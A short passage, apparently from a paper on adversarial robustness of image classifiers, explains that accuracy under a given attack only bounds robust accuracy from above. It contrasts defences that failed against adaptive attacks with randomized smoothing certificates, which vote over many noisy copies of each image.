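Accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. Ye and colleagues note that many defences of this type failed once attackers adapted to them. Smoothing certificates avoid this problem, but they require classifying many noisy copies of each image and taking a vote, while the adapted network uses one.
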